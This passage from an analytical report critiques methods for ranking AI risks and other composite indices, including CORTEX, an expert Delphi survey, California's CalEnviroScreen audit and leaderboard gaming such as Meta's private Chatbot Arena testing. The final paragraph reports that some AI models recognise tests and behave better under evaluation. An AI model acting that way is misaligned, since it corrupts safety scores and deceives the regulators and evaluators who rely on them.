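Their other tests changed the data or the order of the groups. They swapped neighbouring groups at random, one, two or five times, and generated 20 scenarios for each number of swaps. The resulting rankings of harm had rank correlations of 0.97 or more with one another, where 1 means an identical order. But one swap of neighbours can change a score by at most 0.11, and by that much only if all the annotations concern one of the two groups. The scores for political and financial harm differ by 0.34, so a few swaps could hardly have closed the gap.

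They also deleted between 10 and 80 percent of the annotations at random. Political harm still ranked highest, and financial harm and autonomy still ranked lowest. Random deletion leaves the expected shares unchanged, so this tests whether 816 annotations are enough. Random deletion can't imitate the gaps in real incident records, which are missing some kinds of events far more than others.

Freely reordering the groups is the most revealing test, and the scores vary widely under it. Physical harm can score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order. Vei and colleagues found these limits by choosing the most extreme order for each category separately, so the categories could not all reach them at once. But reversing the shared order of severity is enough to overturn the ranking, because each score would become 1 minus its old value. Financial harm would then come first at 0.49 and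 political harm last at 0.15.

A full reversal would implausibly put artists above everyone else, but a regulator could reasonably put vulnerable groups above the general public. This would raise the score for physical harm, which hurts vulnerable groups more often than any other group. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and invite users to replace it. That is fair, but it means the claim that political harm is the most urgent is also illustrative.

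### The five layers of CORTEX

*CORTEX* ranks 29 groups of technical failure, such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and leaks of personal data. Its developers build the score in five layers:

1. **Likelihood and impact.** Likelihood, from 0 to 5, depends on how often the failure appears in the AI Incident Database. Impact, from 1 to 5, is a judgement about harm, the people exposed and the legal consequences. The developers multiply the two and put the product through a curve, U = 1 − e<sup>−3LI/25</sup>, which keeps it between 0 and 1.
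2. **Context (C) and governance (G).** C is higher for systems used on children or patients. G is higher for systems under stricter legal oversight.
3. **Technical surface (T).** This is higher for systems that are opaque, unstable or open to attack.
4. **Environment (E) and residual risk (R).** E is higher for systems open to the public, and R for systems with weak safeguards.
5. **Simulation.** The developers vary all the inputs at random and record how much the score moves.

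The score is a weighted average:

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

Discriminatory outcomes are rated 5 for both likelihood and impact, so U is 0.95. The published ranking is based on a general-purpose chatbot open to the public, with C at 0.70, G at 0.75, T at 0.60, E at 0.70 and R at 0.60. These values give a score of 0.77, the highest of the 29.

All 29 groups get the same five values for layers 2 to 4, which add up to 0.4375 after weighting, so these layers don't affect the ranking. The curve in layer 1 doesn't change the order either, because a higher product of likelihood and impact always gives a higher U. So the published ranking is the order of likelihood times impact.

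That product takes only 12 different values across the 29 groups, so many groups tie. Six share second place at 0.756. When the developers simulated the "top five", they included discriminatory outcomes and four of these six. They left out the other two, demographic bias and toxic or misleading outputs, despite their equal scores.

The constant of 0.4375 also determines most of the labels. *CORTEX* labels a score critical at 0.85 or above and minimal below 0.30. With these values, no failure of the chatbot could be critical, because the highest possible score is below 0.79. None could be minimal either, because even a failure with a likelihood of 0, such as misplaced trust caused by a system's interface, scores 0.438.

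The middle layers do matter when a regulator compares different systems. The developers suggest default values for six types of system, including chatbots, recruitment algorithms and diagnostic assistants in healthcare. Three of the invented AI uses roughly match these types. With the default values, discriminatory outcomes would score 0.90 in medical triage, 0.86 in hiring software and 0.77 in companion chatbots. Any given failure would score highest in medical triage and lowest in companion chatbots, however often it happened in each product, because likelihood comes from one count for all systems.

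The governance value is also odd because it rises both when the law requires more oversight and when a company's own procedures are auditable and externally validated. A company could therefore raise its risk score by submitting to outside audits, unless the audits improved its safeguards enough to lower R by at least as much.

The curve is steep at the bottom and flat at the top, so raising the product from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. This is the opposite of the effect the developers describe, which is to amplify the most dangerous combinations.

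### What the CORTEX simulation can show

In layer 5, the developers varied likelihood and impact by up to 10 percent in either direction and drew the five other inputs from bell-shaped distributions around their chosen values. They drew 1,000 samples for each of ten groups. For discriminatory outcomes, the median score was 0.769, and 90 percent of samples scored 0.783 or lower. The median is close to the original score of 0.770 because the ranges are centred on the original inputs.

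The standard deviation was between 0.011 and 0.015 for all ten groups, and most of it came from the spread the developers assumed in the five shared inputs. Doubling that spread would have roughly doubled the uncertainty. The developers call this step Bayesian, but Bayesian methods revise an estimate using new evidence, and the simulation they describe uses none.

Some of their conclusions also conflict with the formula. They report that discriminatory outcomes are most sensitive to context and governance, and prompt injection to technical surface, but in a weighted average with fixed weights, a given change in context has the same effect on every group. They write that lowering residual risk from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for missing audit trails by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the formula the score would fall by 0.0075.

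None of this tests *CORTEX* scores against actual harm. The incident counts are based on real incidents, but the counts in the published table add up to 624, while the developers describe sorting more than 1,200 incidents. They partly checked the impact levels against severity ratings from the MIT tracker, which are also judgements. The simulation tests whether the score stays stable when the inputs change slightly. A useful test would be to score the 29 groups on incidents up to a given year and check whether the top-scoring groups caused the most harm the following year. The developers acknowledge the gaps in incident reporting and their reliance on expert judgement for impact, and they list models of harm built from real data as future work.

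### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ranked 24 risks with the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The panel came from 37 countries, and 214 of its members completed every round. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

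For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. Two of them look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
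| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap, which they accepted, where a loss of $50 billion has no level. The scale also implies a trade-off between lives and money, which differs by level. The lower limits are one casualty and $1 million at level 3, but a million deaths and $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, at level 5. Saeri and colleagues concede that the kinds of harm may not be equivalent within a level, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather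 than one million.

The five risks with the highest average severity, if governments and companies take no new measures, are:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe AI races) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
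| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

### When the leaders are indistinguishable

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. If experts' individual averages had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the mean of 80 experts would have a standard error of about 0.08, which is larger than the gap. The intervals in the table are for the chance of catastrophe, and all five include 17.5 percent. This overlap gives no good reason to rank one of the five above another, though it doesn't prove that the risks are equal. The intervals also measure only how much the average depends on which experts took part, and the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction.

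Different people also rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own fields, so a difference between two risks' ratings may be partly due to differences between the specialists who rated them.

The mean also hides how likely the experts think a catastrophe is, which is what a regulator would most want to know. An expert who puts 50 points on level 3 and 50 on level 4 gives a mean of 3.5. So does one who puts 50 on level 2 and 50 on level 5, although the first expert gives a catastrophe no chance and the second gives it a 50% chance. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but the experts think a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is about five percentage points more likely.

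MIT's *Severity Rankings*, the survey's public display, sorts the risks by the catastrophic level by default, but readers can switch to mean severity. Switching moves competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth among the five leading risks. The page misleadingly describes the catastrophic figure as the percentage of experts who chose "Catastrophic". Each expert spread points over all five levels, so the 21.5 percent is an average probability, not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe.

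The ranking changes again if governments and companies adopt the survey's "pragmatic mitigations." Mean severity then falls by 0.36 to 0.53 points, at least seven times the gap between the five top-ranked risks. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics drops to 7 percent. Environmental harm, at 12 percent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent, are among the risks that stay above 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues described these measures only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

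At the end, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), power centralization (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), loss of consensus reality (21.6 percent), and dangerous capabilities (21.6 percent). Only three of these are among the five most severe risks. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, ranks eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. For a regulator deciding whether to look at companion chatbots, the choice between ranking by concern and ranking by severity matters more than small differences in severity scores.

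Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks that are prominent outside their own fields, or that their concerns include things the severity scale misses. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, because slow damage to millions of people's judgement or friendships is hard to place on a scale built around deaths and financial losses.

A regulator can still use a ranking like this by treating the top-ranked risks as one group, then choosing among them on other grounds, such as its legal powers or the chance that an intervention would work. For example, a consumer protection agency can act on false information more easily than on a race between AI companies. The survey didn't cover how easy each risk is to reduce, so the regulator would have to find that out separately.

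Unlike the scores from AI Harmonics and *CORTEX*, the experts' answers are forecasts for the period up to September 2030. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Saeri and colleagues caution against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85 percent or more. They point out that the risks are probably linked and that the experts did not estimate the combined chance. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. By 2030 it may be clear whether the panel was too pessimistic overall, but a few events are unlikely to show whether it ranked the risks correctly, because their estimated chances are so close.

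### Priorities without a score

The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 prioritizes AI risks without calculating a score. It divides them into five areas and describes the evidence and severity for each in words. According to the report, misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems are the most pressing today. Effects on jobs, education and thinking build up slowly, and catastrophic risks have limited evidence but potentially severe consequences. The report's contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how regulators set priorities.

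The report then sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how much time there is to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Each combination leads to a different response:

- **Urgent, with fairly local effects:** act quickly to contain the harm.
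- **Less urgent, with wide effects that build up:** monitor over the long term and adjust early.
- **Urgent, with wide effects that are hard to reverse:** test before release and keep the means to intervene.
- **Less urgent, with local effects that are easy to correct:** manage routinely and review from time to time.

The grid resembles a risk matrix but avoids one of the usual faults by not combining its two judgements into a single rank. In the invented example, coding agents that can break into computer systems would need testing before release, and emotional dependence on companion chatbots would need long-term monitoring. A regulator with separate teams for testing and monitoring could start on both, but the grid wouldn't help a regulator with a single team decide which to do first. It also has no numerical thresholds, so two officials could easily put the same product in different places.

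The table compares the methods.

| Work | What it ranks | Inputs | Combining rule | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Harmonics, by Vei and colleagues | Nine categories of harm | 816 expert annotations, an assumed order of nine groups | Average rank of the groups harmed, rescaled | Swaps, free reordering, random deletion; no comparison with outcomes |
| Criticality Index, as used by Vei and colleagues | The same nine categories | The same shares and order | The same average rank on a 0 to 1 scale | Agreement with AI Harmonics, which follows from algebra |
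| *CORTEX* | 29 groups of technical failure | Incident counts, judged impact, five values for the system | Weighted average of transformed likelihood × impact and the five values | Simulation with assumed ranges; no comparison with outcomes |
| Severity ratings, by Saeri and colleagues | 24 risks | Probabilities from 34 to 163 experts per risk | Mean of levels 1 to 5, weighted by probability | Intervals for the panel's averages; forecasts run to September 2030 |
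| Top concerns, by Saeri and colleagues | The same 24 risks | Each expert's three choices | Share of experts choosing the risk | Comparison with the severity ranks, which differ |
| Priority grid, by the World Internet Conference | Four types of situation, without a score | Model tests, incident counts, expert assessments | Judgement of urgency and consequences | Regular review as evidence changes; no thresholds |

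## How much the ranking depends on the builder's choices

In the invented example, hiring software overtook triage when percentile ranks replaced min–max scaling, and coding agents climbed when capability got more weight. Each comparison changed one choice and kept the others fixed. A real builder makes all the choices together, so a regulator needs to know how far the ranking moves across every reasonable combination. Uncertainty analysis measures that movement, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause it. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*, proposed using both while an index is still being built.

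### Rebuilding the index many times

The work has four steps:

1. List the choices that a competent builder could have made differently, and the defensible options for each.
2. Rebuild the index under every combination of options. Where there are too many, because a weight can take any value, draw a thousand or more combinations at random (Monte Carlo simulation).
3. Record each unit's rank in every version, and report the range.
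4. Work out how much of the variation in a unit's rank comes from each choice.

Two options for each of three choices give eight versions of the index in the invented example. The indicators can be min–max scaled or converted to percentile ranks, weighted equally or with 45 percent on capability, and combined by an average or a root mean square.

| Weights | Scale | Combining rule | Chatbots | Hiring software | Coding agents | Triage |
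|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Min–max | Average | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Equal | Min–max | Root of averaged squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Equal | Percentile | Average | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Equal | Percentile | Root of averaged squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Capability 45% | Either | Either (four versions) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Chatbots come first in all eight. Each of the other three uses ranks anywhere from second to fourth.

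Step 4 uses a ratio of variances. Let Y be the rank of one AI use and X one of the choices:

S<sub>X</sub> = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average rank under one option of X, taken over all the other choices. Var(E[Y | X]) is the variance of those averages across the options. Dividing it by Var(Y), the total variance of the rank, gives the fraction of that total that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on X. Paruolo and colleagues use the same ratio to measure an indicator's influence on an index.

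For coding agents, the average rank is 3.5 with equal weights and 2 with the heavier weight on capability. The variance of those two averages is 0.5625 and the variance of all eight ranks is 0.6875, so the choice of weights accounts for 82 percent of the variance in rank.

| AI use | Weights | Combining rule | Scale | Combinations of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | 89% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
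| Coding agents | 82% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Medical triage | 4% | 39% | 4% | 52% |

The last column shows what remains after the separate shares, which arises when the effect of one choice depends on another. For triage, this remainder is more than half. Starting from the first version in the table, changing only the rule drops triage from second to fourth, and changing only the scale or only the weights drops it to third. These separate drops add up to four places, but changing all three together drops triage only one place, to third.

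The results suggest that people who disagree about coding agents can ignore the scale and focus on the weight given to capability.

### Which choices to include

The shares describe only the options that the builder listed, and a large share is no cause for concern if the ranking barely changes. In the *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which ranks 185 economies, 83 percent of the rank uncertainty came from the weights, 16 percent from noise in the data and under 1 percent from the scale. But the total uncertainty was very small, since the 1,000 simulated rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.997 with the original.

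A builder can also make a ranking look stable by testing only small changes. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, shifted its two largest category weights by 5 percentage points, and the rank correlation stayed above 0.99. *CORTEX* varied its inputs by similarly small amounts. Someone who disagrees with a 20 percent weight probably wants to change it by more than 5 points. In AI Harmonics, by contrast, freely reordering the victim groups could overturn the ranking.

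*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI. An independent audit rebuilt the ranking 47 ways: 42 combinations of seven scales, three sets of weights and two combining rules, plus five methods based on ranks or pairwise comparisons. Changing the scale moved countries least. Using geometric averages moved them most, especially with equal weights. Many countries have zeros on the survey indicators, so the auditors had to add 50 points to every pillar score before multiplying to soften the effect.

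The published rank intervals leave out geometric averages. They come from 15 versions that use linear scales and arithmetic averages, with each country's highest and lowest ranks dropped. Even so, China is 42nd with an interval of 40 to 72, and South Africa is 77th with an interval of 48 to 79, so China's official rank is near the best in its interval and South Africa's is near the worst. Norway is first throughout. Adeleke and colleagues say the narrower set of versions is easier to interpret and matches their own method. Leaving out an option is fair if it is wrong for the subject, but its large effect on the ranks is a reason to include it.

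When the builder's choices change, items at the top and bottom of a ranking tend to keep their places, while those in the middle move more. This is mostly because scores bunch together in the middle, so a small change in score moves an item past many others. *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?* (2025), an index of London boroughs, shows the same pattern. Instability in the middle is a problem for funding or inspection cutoffs, which usually fall somewhere between the extremes.

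### The audit of California's index

California's cutoff is the 75th percentile. Benjamin Huynh, the critic who told CalMatters that composite indicators are exploratory tools, led an audit of CalEnviroScreen 4.0, the previous version. The audit was published as Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*. The details below come from its 2023 preprint, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, which gives the same funding estimate.

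The team first rebuilt the official index from its documentation, with 8,035 tracts and 21 indicators. Their scores matched the state's to eight decimal places. Then they changed three things, separately and together:

- **Scale.** Z-scores replaced percentiles.
- **Combining rule.** An average of the pollution and population halves replaced their product.
- **Health indicators.** The team added survey data on asthma, heart disease, chronic lung disease, kidney disease and cancer to the three existing health measures.

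| Change to the official version | Share of all tracts that change status |
|---|---|
| Average | 1.4% |
| More health indicators | 4.3% |
| Average, more health indicators | 4.8% |
| Z-scores | 5.4% |
| Z-scores, more health indicators | 7.9% |
| Z-scores, average | 8.4% |
| All three | 9.8% |
| At least one of the seven versions above | 16.1% |

These percentages are shares of all tracts in the state. Because the top quarter always contains the same number of tracts, each tract that enters displaces another. Switching to z-scores, with no other change, therefore replaces about 11 percent of the designated tracts, or about 2.7 percent of all tracts. The 16.1 percent is about 1,300 tracts whose status depends on which of eight versions the state uses.

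Ranks varied most at the cutoff, where the variation mattered most. Huynh and colleagues estimate that a tract there could move by up to 44 percentile ranks between versions, compared with 18 at the 95th percentile. Each percentile rank covers about 80 tracts, so 44 percentile ranks is about 3,500 places. The 44 and 18 figures are the upper ends of 95 percent prediction intervals, so most tracts at the cutoff move less.

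Huynh and colleagues call their alterations small and think 16.1 percent is probably an underestimate, because they did not try every plausible version. Whether the alterations are small is debatable. Switching from percentiles to z-scores has the largest effect, and California's scientists chose percentiles because they distrust the distances between values in their data. The versions that keep percentiles each change only 1.4 to 4.8 percent of tracts. However, the audit found that an indicator's 60th and 80th percentiles are typically 0.6 standard deviations apart, while its 80th and 99th are 2.6 apart. Percentiles treat those gaps as nearly equal, which discards a lot of information if the extreme pollution readings are real.

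Leaving out a component had a similar effect. Dropping the exposure indicators changed the status of 16.9 percent of tracts, and dropping any one of the other three components changed 7.4 to 8.1 percent. Using more detailed local data on poverty and housing changed only 1.9 percent.

In the audit, Huynh and colleagues also compared the climate funding that tracts just above and just below the cutoff received between 2017 and 2021. These tracts are nearly alike, so a jump in funding at the cutoff is good evidence that designation caused it. Designation raised funding by an estimated 104 percent (95 percent interval 62 to 145). For 2,007 tracts over four years, that is $2.08 billion ($1.56 to $2.41 billion), or about $1 million per tract. Other estimation methods gave increases between 79 and 168 percent.

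The comparison is most reliable for tracts near the cutoff, and applying it to places far above, such as Parlier, requires an assumption. The funding estimate also uses version 3.0 designations, because too few projects had yet relied on version 4.0, so it and the 16.1 percent figure come from different versions. Neither limitation matters much for a tract at the 74th percentile.

### Which groups gain from which version

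Huynh told Piedmont Exedra that people who build such models are "implicitly deciding who gets funding and who doesn't." In the audit, for example, when all three changes were made, more tracts where many people of colour live in poverty qualified, but designation fell among people of colour overall.

The health indicators explain part of the trade-off. Low birth weight, which disproportionately affects Black infants, was one of only three health measures in version 4.0. Adding cancer and kidney disease makes medical sense because both are linked to pollution, and cancer also disproportionately affects Black people, though by a smaller margin. But each addition makes low birth weight count for less in the index, and tracts with large Black populations lose their designation.

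The choice of data source matters for immigrants, and no choice is neutral between groups. The state measures asthma by emergency room visits, but some groups go to emergency rooms less often even when they are ill. When Huynh and colleagues used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with at least 30 percent foreign-born residents qualified.

Someone could exploit these choices. Huynh and colleagues used a computer search to find the versions of the index that designated the most and the fewest tracts in state assembly districts held by a given party. The search could change the scale, the combining rule, the health indicators and the weight of each indicator, from 0.1 to 0.9. For the party with fewer designated tracts, it found versions that raised that number by 39 percent or cut it by 34 percent.

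There is no sign that anyone in California has done this. The search also had more freedom than a real official would, because it could weight one indicator nine times as heavily as another, and outsiders would question an official who did that. But few people outside a statistics office would notice the choice of scale or combining rule, and a builder might lean towards a convenient version without intending to cheat.

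### Accepting the choices of several models

Huynh and colleagues' most developed remedy is to designate every tract that at least one of several models selects. California had already partly done this in CalEPA's *Updated Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2022), which carried over the 2017 tracts. Combining the two editions cut the list's sensitivity by 40.7 percent. Adding the audit's own alternative model as a third brought the total cut to 71 percent and made the list only 10 percent longer.

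Using more than one model works because a tract near one model's cutoff is often well inside another's. It also reduces competition between groups, since a tract with many foreign-born residents can qualify without displacing one with many low-weight births.

Designating every tract that any of the models selects spreads the same money over more places. Designation would have been worth about $632 million over the four years to the 400 tracts that only the alternative model would have added, and with a fixed fund that money would have to come from other tracts. A union can also admit a tract because of one bad model, so each model in it needs its own justification. Huynh and colleagues mention other approaches that take uncertainty into account, such as averaging several models, funding in tiers, or a lottery in which higher-scoring tracts have better odds. Unlike a union, tiers or a lottery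 would treat tracts just above and just below the cutoff more alike.

### The agency's own test and the National Academies' advice

OEHHA's *Sensitivity Analyses of the CalEnviroScreen Model and Indicators* (2013) examined the question a decade earlier, using a draft of the first version with 17 indicators and 1,769 ZIP codes instead of tracts. It looked at changes in the top 10 percent, or 177 ZIP codes.

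- Removing one indicator changed between 4.5 percent of the top group (education) and 15.8 percent (toxic releases from facilities).
- Ranking by pollution alone changed 38 percent, by population characteristics alone 49 percent, and by socioeconomic factors alone 51 percent.
- Adding the halves instead of multiplying them changed 12 ZIP codes. None of the original 177 fell below the top 15 percent.
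- Two designs that required high values on both halves missed the ZIP code with the most pollution and the one with the most vulnerable residents, which OEHHA counted against them.

OEHHA concluded that the index was "relatively robust" to removing indicators and to modest changes in structure. It also took the changes in the results as a sign that each indicator made a distinct contribution. Since OEHHA interpreted both stability and change in the model's favor, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the model. The analysis would have been a real test if OEHHA had set a threshold beforehand, such as "no single choice should replace more than a tenth of the list".

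The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that adding scores instead of multiplying them makes little difference. The agency varied one choice at a time and never tested a change of scale, which had the largest effect of the three changes in the audit. It also studied the top tenth, where ranks are steadier, but CalEPA adopted the top quarter as its cutoff the following year.

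Education's apparent importance depends on how it is tested. In version 4.0, a tract's education level alone predicts its designation very well. A randomly chosen designated tract has a worse education figure than a randomly chosen undesignated one 91 percent of the time. For pesticide use the share is 52 percent, barely better than chance. Yet in the 2013 edition, removing education changed the results less than removing any other indicator. The editions differ, but the likely reason is that education overlaps with poverty, language and the other social indicators, so the rest of the index carries the same information without it. An indicator can therefore correlate strongly with the ranking while adding little to it.

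In 2024, the National Academies advised the White House on its screening tool and asked for more analysis than OEHHA had done. In Recommendation 9, they call for builders to carry out and document both uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, varying choices such as the indicators and their thresholds, the structure, the scale, the weights, the combining rule, and the criteria for the final designation. For the White House tool, they recommend a global analysis, which varies many parameters together by Monte Carlo simulation, over a local one, which varies one at a time. They consider a global analysis crucial when a tool is used to direct large sums of money.

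The National Academies see two practical uses for the analysis beyond quality control. It shows which data gaps are worth paying to close, and it lets officials tell residents how certain their neighbourhood's label is. In the 2026 dispute over San Francisco, that information would have been more useful to residents of the tracts that lost their place between the draft and final versions than the reply that scores are relative.

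### Far fewer units, much thinner data

An AI regulator can use the same four steps, but removing a row matters more when the list is short. Removing one of 8,035 tracts leaves the other percentiles practically unchanged, while removing one of four AI uses can reorder the other three. If the regulator drops companion chatbots, perhaps because another agency has taken them over, min–max scaling with equal weights gives hiring software 0.63, triage 0.50 and coding agents 0.33. Hiring software and triage swap places, although nothing about either has changed. The test should therefore include removing each row in turn.

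Taking the union of the models is also not useful with only four uses. If a regulator inspected every use that ranked in the top two in any of the eight versions, it would inspect all four. With thirty uses, the method might add a few names and be worth having. Summary figures also become coarse, since one use in thirty is 3 percent of the list, and publishing each use's range of ranks by name is more informative.

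A table with strongly conflicting columns needs particular care, and the invented AI table is one, since capability runs against everything else. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) tried 17 methods on ten fictitious countries with deliberately conflicting indicators. Thirteen methods had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 with a plain average, but two that take their weights from the data had correlations of about 0.55. For sensitive rankings, the article recommends asking whether a single index is justified and publishing the separate indicators beside it.

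Thin data are the larger problem. The California audit varied how the state builds its index but took the measurements as given, and Huynh and colleagues list the lack of information on measurement error as a limitation. For AI incidents, that error could easily affect the ranking more than any choice of formula. In the first of the eight versions, hiring software would overtake triage if its true number of incidents were above 140 instead of the recorded 40. That would be the case if the press reported fewer than two in seven incidents, which is quite possible for a harm that victims seldom notice. The builder should treat such gaps as another choice and let each count vary over a range that reflects how well that kind of harm is recorded.

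The ranking can also depend on how the builder fills in missing values. Most countries in the responsible AI index ranked about the same whether the auditors estimated missing values or set them to zero, but Antigua and Barbuda and the State of Palestine moved by 10 places or more. Adeleke and colleagues concede that the estimation method, rather than actual policy, may have influenced those two ranks. An AI regulator would have many more missing values.

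A ranking that is stable across versions can still be wrong, because every version leaves out any harm that no column measures. All eight versions of the invented index use the same four columns, and all eight versions of California's index leave out indoor air. Agreement between versions can therefore make a ranking look more reliable than it is.

The audit was possible because California publishes its data and its formula. An AI index would probably rely partly on user counts and on tests of models without their safeguards, which companies treat as confidential. Outsiders could not rebuild the index from a published ranking alone. A regulator that wants the same scrutiny would have to publish at least the normalised scores, or give independent auditors access to the confidential data.

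## Gaming by those who are scored and those who build the score

Once inspectors use a score to decide whom to visit, some people will want to change the score without changing the underlying risk. A company can leave incidents out of its reports or behave well only where it is measured. The people who build the index can adjust its formula or inputs until it produces the ranking they or their superiors want.

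### Companies that keep quiet about incidents

Suppose two chatbot companies each cause 100 harmful incidents in a year. One trains its staff to report problems and reports 90 of the incidents. The other reports 20. The first company looks four and a half times as dangerous by report count, so it gets inspected.

Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that acute hospitals in England that reported more incidents also had better ratings for risk management, and their staff thought better of how the hospital handled errors. Reporting rates had no apparent connection with death rates. A regulator that ranked those hospitals by reported incidents would have sent inspectors to some of the more careful ones.

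When some companies hide incidents, the positions of companies that hid nothing can also change. The table shows the invented example, with min–max scaling and equal weights, as companion chatbot makers report fewer and fewer of their 400 incidents.

| Chatbot incidents on record | Companion chatbots | Hiring software | Coding agents | Medical triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
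| 100 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

If only 100 of the chatbots' 400 incidents are recorded, their score stays at 0.73 because they still have the highest count, but hiring software's score rises from 0.35 to 0.42, tying with triage. Chatbots lose first place only when fewer than 23 of their incidents are recorded.

Min–max scaling therefore gives the worst offender little reason to hide a moderate number of incidents. A fixed reference of 100 incidents gives it a strong reason, because the same concealment cuts the chatbots' incident score from 4 to 1. A regulator that chooses the fixed scale to see real improvement also has to worry more that a falling score reflects hidden incidents.

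Penalties for concealment can correct the incentive. Let each reported incident add 1 point to a company's score, and each hidden one add k points if the regulator finds it, which happens with probability q. A company that cares only about its score will report when:

q × k > 1

If the regulator finds one hidden incident in five, the penalty multiplier k has to be above 5. For harms that victims seldom notice, such as unfair rejections by hiring software, the detection rate q may be close to zero, and no penalty a court would accept could make up for that.

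### The best of 27 versions

Public AI leaderboards show what companies do when a high score is worth money. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, lets anyone type a request and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

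"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. The gain comes partly from luck. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead implies that the model would win 53 percent of its contests against an equally good rival, when it would really win half. Where many models have similar ratings, that small edge can move a model up several places.

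Meta also used the leaderboard in a cruder way. The Llama 4 model that reached second place in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned to please voters, and the publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from providers, and they changed the policy.

The large companies also had an advantage in data. Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the votes and requests, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30 percent. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests drawn from the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. That could reflect a better model or one that has learned what Arena voters ask, and a test made of Arena requests can't show which.

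The Arena's operators disputed much of this in a public reply. They said that their testing policy was no secret, that any provider could submit more models, and that ArenaHard does not use human votes. They also objected that the simulations treated all versions as draws from one pool, even though a company that tests many versions may find one that is better. This last point is fair, and the voting data alone cannot show how much of a winner's lead is luck. The operators could settle the question by counting only votes cast after the company has chosen a version, because luck in earlier votes does not carry over to new ones. Several of the critics disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models in the Arena.

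"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly recommends that a model's score stay public once a company submits the model, a rule that would also suit a regulator. It also suggests a published limit on the number of private versions a company can test, for example three at a time. Under these rules, a company that asked for a retest after every disappointing result would at least leave a public record of its attempts.

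### Products that recognise the test

A company can also get a good result by making its product behave differently during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official laboratory procedure and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers from West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

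Researchers have found that some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use and sometimes behave better in the test, which can happen without anyone intending it. A capability score may then be too low, and a safety score too high. As with Volkswagen, a regulator can compare test results with records of what the product does for real customers. But only the company has those records, and users have good reasons not to want officials reading their conversations.

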